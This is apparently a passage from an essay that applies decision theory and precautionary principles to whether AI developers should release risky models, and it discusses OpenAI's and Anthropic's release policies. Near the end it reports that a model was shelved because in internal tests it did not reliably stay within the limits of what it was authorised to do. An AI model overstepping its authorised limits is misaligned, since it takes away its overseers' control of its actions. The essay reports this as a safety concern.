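All three users prefer the release to a certain 2, and all three non-users prefer that the developer withhold it. Knowing their attitudes to risk would not change either group's decision, because the groups disagree over a release that would benefit them differently. The non-users would have the same complaint even if every user signed a consent form. The developer could answer it by sharing the benefits or reducing the danger. A risk-neutral non-user would accept the release if it gave her at least about 7.4 when it went well, and one with a risk function of p² would need about 13.

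In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks what principles people would choose for AI behind a veil of ignorance. He thinks they would want AI to be safe, and would probably rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this last principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. The table shows why someone who might turn out to be a non-user would care about such gaps. But people behind the veil might also turn out to be the dying patient, so the veil does not automatically favour withholding the model.

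A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a small group and then more widely if nothing goes wrong. Suppose that a trial with a few users cannot itself cause the catastrophe and would reveal the danger in four out of five cases where a full release would be catastrophic. If the developer withholds the model whenever the trial reveals a danger, and the trial never raises a false alarm, there is a 95 percent chance of 10, a 4 percent chance of 2 and a 1 percent chance of −100. This plan has an expected utility of 8.58. To someone with a risk function of p² it is worth

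−100 + 0.99² × 102 + 0.95² × 8 = 7.19

which is much better than either an immediate release or a certain 2. A person who follows maximin would still withhold the model, because a small chance of catastrophe remains.

Staged access works in this example because it provides evidence about the model. It provides little evidence about what risks most people would accept, since those who volunteer for early access are probably bolder than average or expect to gain more. The plan also depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. A company can close an online service to new users, but it cannot recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

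### When nobody knows the odds

In real releases, nobody can give a figure like 5 percent with much confidence. Suppose the best estimate anyone can give is that the chance of catastrophe is between 1 and 20 percent. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, release is worth its lowest expected utility, −12, so the developer withholds the model and takes the certain 2. But if withholding would leave people exposed to a rival whose chance of causing a catastrophe is equally uncertain, withholding is worth only −18.4, and the rule favours release. To be consistent, a developer that assumes the worst about its own model must also account for what it doesn't know about a rival's.

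Supporters of caution often appeal to the Precautionary Principle. According to Buchak, its weak form is only the claim that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to avoid precautions. A developer could satisfy the weak form by adding a filter before release, so it doesn't determine what the developer should do. The strong form needs some limit, since almost any new technology might conceivably cause a disaster.

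The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a limit in 2006. His Core Precautionary Principle recommends maximin only in cases that meet Rawls's three conditions: probabilities are unavailable, the cautious option guarantees a satisfactory minimum, and the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can block a technology by imagining a far-fetched disaster.

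Whether a release meets these conditions depends on the model and the alternative. A developer can count how often its model behaves dangerously in a test, but the chance of a catastrophe in the world also depends on who obtains the model and how well others defend themselves. The first condition therefore often holds to some degree, though it may stop holding as evidence accumulates.

The second condition is easiest to meet when the new model is only a little better than one already in use, because most people could manage with the older model for another year. It is much harder to meet when the choice is whether to ever build a system that could cure most diseases, because a dying patient cares a great deal about gains above her guaranteed minimum.

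The third condition excludes many ordinary worries. A model that writes bad poetry or gives poor tax advice may deserve criticism, but the harm is tolerable. A model that could help someone start a pandemic meets the condition, provided there is a realistic account of how it would do so. The guaranteed option must also be safe. If a competitor will soon release a similar model without safeguards, withholding the model is no longer a safe option, so Gardiner's principle no longer clearly requires it.

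The maximin principle best supports withholding a model when it is only slightly better, it might realistically cause a catastrophe, nobody can estimate the chance of that, and no rival is close behind. Even a developer willing to take risks should then wait, because the reason for waiting is the lack of evidence, not the developer's attitude to risk. For the same reason, the developer must look for better evidence, and it cannot rely on its own ignorance indefinitely while refusing to investigate the danger.

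*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's approach altogether. It argues that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation fits our intuitions better than his single principle, and that we cannot rank such practices as stronger or weaker. A captain in fog, for example, can slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn without staying in port. This criticism is useful even to someone who accepts Gardiner's conditions, because maximin compares only the options being considered. A developer that considers only full release and permanent withholding may overlook a trial, a delay or a version without the dangerous abilities.

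A developer can also treat precaution as a rule about evidence and refuse to accept that a model is safe until the evidence meets a high standard. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which wants to release the model and usually knows the most about it. The developer must still decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how harmful an unnecessary delay would be.

### Reasons that developers have given

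Developers' public statements rarely fit just one of these grounds. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in "Path to Astra" that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the most serious level in the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

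The stated reason for the policy is how much damage the model's abilities could do. A risk-neutral developer could give the same reason, since restricting a few dangerous abilities may prevent a great loss while most users keep most of the benefits. The policy also fits a concern for third parties, because the people an attacker might target have not agreed to the risk. But it does not depend on any particular view of their attitudes to risk, since hardly anyone would accept a serious attack on their own hospital or bank for so little in return.

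Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. These results are new evidence about the model. If such results raised the estimated chance of catastrophe in the invented example from 5 percent to 10 percent, the expected utility of release would fall from 4.5 to −1, and even a risk-neutral developer would withhold the model.

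Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes rules for managing severe risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

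This fits the version of the example in which withholding the model is also risky. The reason is good if stopping would only let a less careful company go first, but poor if both companies' models would add to the danger. Anthropic's rivals could give the same reason. Two developers who would each rather wait if the other did may both release dangerous models if each expects the other to go ahead. Bostrom thinks a developer with a clear lead loses relatively little by pausing, because the pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up. But he adds that the leading companies are now only months apart.

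Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to this problem in "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026). According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it.

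Outside evaluators could help estimate the missing probabilities, and would be more credible than a company judging its own product. Coordination could make withholding safer by reducing the danger from rivals, which would restore the certain 2 in the example and much of the case for caution. But neither would show what risks the public is willing to accept. Even if companies agreed on a common pace and had good estimates of the danger, they would still need someone with the authority to decide whether a 3 percent chance of catastrophe was low enough.
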